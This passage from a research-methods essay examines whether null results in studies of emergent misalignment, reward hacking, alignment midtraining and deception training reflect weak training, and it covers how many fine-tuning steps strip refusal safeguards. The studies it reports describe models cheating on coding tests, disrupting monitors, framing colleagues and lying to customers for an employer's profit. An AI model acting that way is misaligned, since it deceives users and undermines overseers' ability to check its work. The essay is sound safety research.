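A delay may be worth less for a model than for a safe, because a burglar has to open each safe separately, while one attacker who does the extra training can share the altered weights with everyone. The defender must also choose a safeguard before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train. If removing a safeguard took very little training to begin with, ten times as much may still be practical. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report resistance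 to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the highest figure from outside testers is several hundred.

A developer can still make a useful claim if it states the training budget. An invented example might read: "We fine-tuned the protected model on this harmful dataset for up to 3,000 steps, using LoRA and full-weight training, four learning rates and five seeds. Harmfulness stayed below 0.1 in every run that preserved at least 90% of the model's general ability. The same attacks raised the undefended model's harmfulness above 0.5." The developer should also report the protected model's general ability before the attack, how well it learned a harmless task, and the result of the worst run rather than the average. The claim would not cover 10,000 steps, a different dataset or an untried learning-rate schedule.

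## Honesty and broad misalignment reported as unchanged

When researchers attack a refusal safeguard, they train the model on the behaviour they later test. Studies of honesty and broad misalignment usually test for changes in behaviour the model wasn't directly trained on. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. A model can write insecure code every time and still answer ordinary questions as before, so a good score on the training task doesn't show that the experiment could have produced the wider effect.

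The effect on unrelated questions may also be small. Suppose training moves a model's score by 15 points on questions close to the training data, and by a tenth as much on unrelated questions. The test must then detect a 1.5-point change, but with 150 unrelated questions and two models that each answer about 90% of them acceptably, the 95% interval for the difference is about seven points either way.

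A known-positive run is also harder to find for broad misalignment than for refusal. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples will break refusal in most chat models, but no dataset reliably produces emergent misalignment in all of them.

### LoRA rank and task loss

Cundy (2025) tested one explanation for this broad misalignment in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post for the research organisation FAR.AI. A LoRA update of limited rank may have too little capacity to teach the model to write insecure code, so training instead strengthens a malicious character that the model can already play. If so, very low ranks should teach the model little, high ranks should teach it the skill, and misalignment should peak in between. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each.

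Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased. Misalignment rose to about 2% at a rank of around 50 and then fell. Held-out loss is the natural manipulation check here, but it would have misled a team looking for the strongest effect, because the models that learned the task best were not the most misaligned.

The peak is uncertain. Most of the effect came from two of the eight standard questions. If all of it did, a 2% average would mean about 8% on each of those two and nothing on the rest. The scoring also excluded incoherent answers. Models with lower loss more often answered in code, which the judge tended to rate as incoherent, so the decline at high ranks may partly reflect discarded answers. Cundy also had to compress the weights to 4 bits for ranks above 192, so those runs differ from the others in more than rank. The results at low ranks are not a general rule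 either, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 LoRA matrices.

Cundy found no misalignment with a second dataset, "evil numbers", which trains a model to continue lists of numbers. He gives this null result one sentence and no loss figure. When Domingues and colleagues test models trained on this dataset, they include a number list and a request to continue it in the prompts, because the effect depends on that format. Cundy doesn't mention doing this. Clarke and colleagues' number lists also left ordinary chat unchanged until they added clean examples. Cundy's result could therefore mean either that the numbers had no effect or that his questions failed to reveal one.

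### Weak results from insecure code

A small open model can become misaligned even if fine-tuning it on insecure code has little effect. The original study of emergent misalignment found a weaker effect in an open-weight coding model than in GPT-4o. Tennant, Timm and colleagues, in *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same insecure code and found only a very minor effect on the standard questions. When they trained the model on 2,752 medical questions with dangerous answers, it became much more misaligned. It also got more facts wrong, in one answer naming Mickey Mouse as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*.

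The medical run is a positive control for the insecure-code run. It shows that this model can become broadly misaligned and that the questions and judge can detect it. The medical dataset was less than half the size of the code dataset, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the weak insecure-code result either. That result showed that insecure code barely affected this model at those settings, but it was not good evidence about small models in general.

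The comparison also doesn't show why medical advice worked better. The medical answers were more blatantly wrong, and they were ordinary prose, like the answers to the test questions. The researchers also told all their open-weight models in the system prompt that they were uncensored, which may have raised the rates.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar ranking in the much larger GPT-4o. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained the model on incorrect answers. Each advice dataset produced more misalignment than insecure code. The researchers attribute this to how they generated the advice, not to anything special about code.

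A dataset that usually causes broad misalignment can produce a null result if researchers dilute it with ordinary chat. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice, but made half of each training set ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, at 18% (plus or minus 8). The researchers attribute the mostly null results to the chat data, and training the same two models without it would test that. The other five models may still be unsafe, because models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on diluted data misbehaved on prompts that resembled the training data.

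### A model that hardly reacted

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets reported to cause emergent misalignment, then tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour on prompts outside the training subject. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after it, they report

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is 0 for no change and 1 if the model now misbehaves every time. Averaged over everything, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. The Qwen model's rate of misaligned answers went from 13.5% to 13.7%.

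The researchers checked that training converged and that the LoRA matrices were active during testing, so this null result didn't come from scoring the original model by mistake. The other seven models all changed under the same procedure. But Qwen3.8-27B is unusual in that only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention. LoRA changed the attention weights in those 16 layers and left the corresponding part of the other 48 untouched, which the researchers suggest limited what the training could do. They also used one seed and a learning rate of 0.00001 for every model, and that rate may have been too low for Qwen3.8-27B even though it was high enough for the other seven.

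Two of the datasets train sycophancy and hallucination directly, so they offer a simple test of whether the training was strong enough to change the model. If Qwen3.8-27B doesn't become more sycophantic after training on sycophantic answers, the training was too weak or changed too little of the model. If it does, the lack of any wider effect is much more interesting. As it stands, the result supports a claim about this training recipe on this model, but doesn't show that the model resists emergent misalignment.

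### Reward hacking with mixed effects

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in the company's own coding environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 with two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, all open-weight. They used reinforcement learning on coding problems that a model could pass by cheating in any of three ways. In one version, the prompt described the cheats but told the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, but the researchers had first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them.

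The researchers checked each stage of training. After the document training, models mentioned the specific cheats in 25% to 30% of answers about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before. The researchers also tracked the cheating rate throughout reinforcement learning and trained a baseline in the same way with the cheats disabled. Both Olmo models learned to cheat after reading the documents, but neither GPT-OSS model did. An unchanged misalignment score for GPT-OSS in the version with document training is therefore no evidence about whether learning to cheat leads to broader misalignment.

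The Olmo models gave a mixed result. These are the misalignment rates for the version with documents, in percent:

| Model | Standard questions | Questions about AI goals and oversight | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
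| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

A team that used only the standard questions would have seen almost no effect. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, which raised the average by about four points but barely changed the scores in the first two columns. Low scores in those columns are therefore weak evidence that a model of this kind is not misaligned.

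The published averages also seem to count two dropped tests as zero. The researchers had dropped these two of the original six tests as unsuitable for open models. For the first model, the four remaining scores average 19.3%, but the published average is 12.8%, which is their sum divided by six.

The baseline drifted slightly towards misalignment without any cheating, which limits what the 7B result can show. The increase for Olmo 32B was clearer. The checks support the researchers' modest null claim that learning to cheat did not produce consistently high misalignment across models and tests, but not the claim that it had no effect.

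### Reward hacking with almost no wider effect

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, report a stronger null result, also from 2026. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b in a wide range of coding environments without telling either model about the cheats. Both learned to cheat, and both cheated more than before in environments they had never seen. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. Yet on the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed at around 1%, and the six tests from the Anthropic study showed no increase. (Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test, but it had done so before training.)

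They also tried to make the effect more likely. Partway through training, they added a prompt that described cheating as profoundly unsafe and prohibited it, hoping that a model that learned to cheat anyway would come to see itself as bad. Cheating dipped and then recovered, and the misalignment scores did not change.

This result is more convincing because both models did become misaligned when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, as in the original study, so the models can develop the problem and the tests can detect it. The reinforcement learning may also have been near its upper limit for GPT-OSS, which began to produce random tokens in a few replies at the end. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that stretch of training and suspect a problem with their settings.

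But the known-positive run used a different training method, so it doesn't show that the reinforcement learning was strong enough. Yudelson and Ivanov say it may not have been, particularly for Kimi, which was harder to train. One reader asked whether they had tried test prompts similar to the training prompts, which might have revealed misalignment tied to the training context. Another said several groups had tried to produce emergent misalignment by teaching reward hacking, failed, and published nothing. If that's true, the published successes make the effect look more common than it is.

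### Midtraining on stories about AI

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. Tice and colleagues reported in 2026 that adding documents about misaligned AI systems during pretraining or midtraining made models choose misaligned actions more often, and that adding documents about aligned systems had the opposite effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on a model about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

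The three models scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues had used to write the documents. The gap was smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly less closely related to the documents. The model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, including a deception test based on real ChatGPT conversations. Each did better on one of the other two. In simulated agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the averages for all three models were statistically indistinguishable.

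The multiple-choice result is a manipulation check because it shows that the documents had an effect that outlasted the reasoning training. The three models also had similar general ability. Scores improved on all but one chat test during reinforcement learning, so these tests could detect at least some changes in alignment.

These checks support the claim that, on most tests, it made little difference to the model's chat behaviour whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well or badly. They don't support the broader claim that midtraining doesn't affect chat behaviour. With either set of documents, the model's chat scores matched or exceeded those of the copy that had seen neither, so the documents did affect distant behaviour. The researchers suggest that either set makes alignment more prominent to the model.

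Weak training could still explain the null results. The gap on the multiple-choice questions was smaller than the roughly 15 points that Tice and colleagues found, and an effect that is small on questions close to the training documents may be too small to detect on tests further from them. OpenAI concedes that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

### Training that left lying unchanged

Standard misalignment questions are a poor guide to honesty. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, one dataset of incorrect mathematics produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, averaged over the eight models, but a deception shift of 0.31. Gemma-4-31B looked almost unaffected overall, at 0.079, but its deception shift was 0.425. A shift that size would take a model that deceived half the time before training to about 71%. However, the deception test compares answers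 with a reference, so a model that has lost knowledge may appear deceptive.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) deals with this problem by first checking that the model knows what a customer is owed. If it does, the test goes on to a conversation in which its employer would profit from denying the claim. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA to favour either the company or the customer, using two seeds, and tested it on unseen cases. It lied in about half of the conversations before training. These are the changes, in percentage points:

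| Training | Change in lying | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on conversations the company won | +1 | −8 to +9 |
| Preference training, towards the company winning | 0 | −8 to +8 |
| Supervised, on conversations a judge marked as lies | +5 | −4 to +13 |
| Preference training, towards conversations marked as lies | +8 | −1 to +15 |
| Reinforcement learning, towards the company winning | +2 | −6 to +10 |
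| Supervised, on conversations the customer won | −11 | −18 to −3 |

The last row shows that this kind of training can change how often a model lies, and that the test can detect an 11-point fall. The test can also detect a large rise, because the same model lied at least 93% of the time when the researchers instructed it to.

It is less clear that the company-favouring runs were strong enough. The untrained model reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10% of sampled conversations and the customer's in 49%, so the company-favouring runs had far fewer successes to train on. The researchers didn't tune the learning rates, and the reinforcement learning lasted 50 steps. The results table gives the frequency, success and detection of lies, but not how often the trained model got the company's preferred outcome on unseen cases, which would be the most direct manipulation check. The researchers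 rightly limit their null result to the training they tried, but even within that limit, the fourth row is compatible with a rise of 15 points.

The manipulation check failed in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). As the first step of a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preferred answers chosen with the help of a lie detector. The share of lies in the training data ranged from 5% to 73%, rising as the detector caught fewer of them. The model's own rate of lying did not rise with that share, as it would have if the model had copied its data. The researchers suggest that one pass through the data was too little. Because the model didn't learn its training data, this null result can't show whether learned lying spreads to other behavior.

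Complete checks are rare in this area. Neither of these two studies includes both proof that the model learned the trained behaviour and tests at a range of training strengths.

### Real limits on generalization

Some of these null results may be correct. There is no general reason to expect a model that learns to cheat on coding tests to also frame a colleague. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a set of cheating techniques rather than a new character. That fits their finding that the models often tried one familiar trick in a new environment and then gave up, even when they could have found an easy way to cheat with a little exploration.

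Repeating an experiment with stronger training can help distinguish weak training from a real limit on generalization. Suppose OpenAI's researchers repeated their experiment with four times as many documents, then 16 times, and the gap on the multiple-choice questions grew from 5 points to 15 and then 40. If the gap on the agent tasks also began to grow, the original null result came from too little training. If that gap stayed within two points, with enough test cases to measure it that precisely, a limit on generalization would be the better explanation.

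Three further findings would strengthen that case. The first is that the same model becomes misaligned on the same tests after training on a different dataset, with the same training method and a similar distance from the base model. The second is that the null result holds on prompts that resemble the training data, and the third is that it holds across several seeds. Yudelson and Ivanov partly showed the first, since their models did become misaligned, but by a different method.

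If Cundy's curve is right, misalignment may peak at a middling LoRA rank and decline as the model learns the task better. A sweep of training strength alone could then miss the effect, so researchers would need to vary the rank as well. Even then, any limit they found on the effect would apply only to the kind of data they tested. In Tennant and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B hardly generalized from insecure code, but fewer than 3,000 medical answers were enough to change its behaviour on questions about philosophy.
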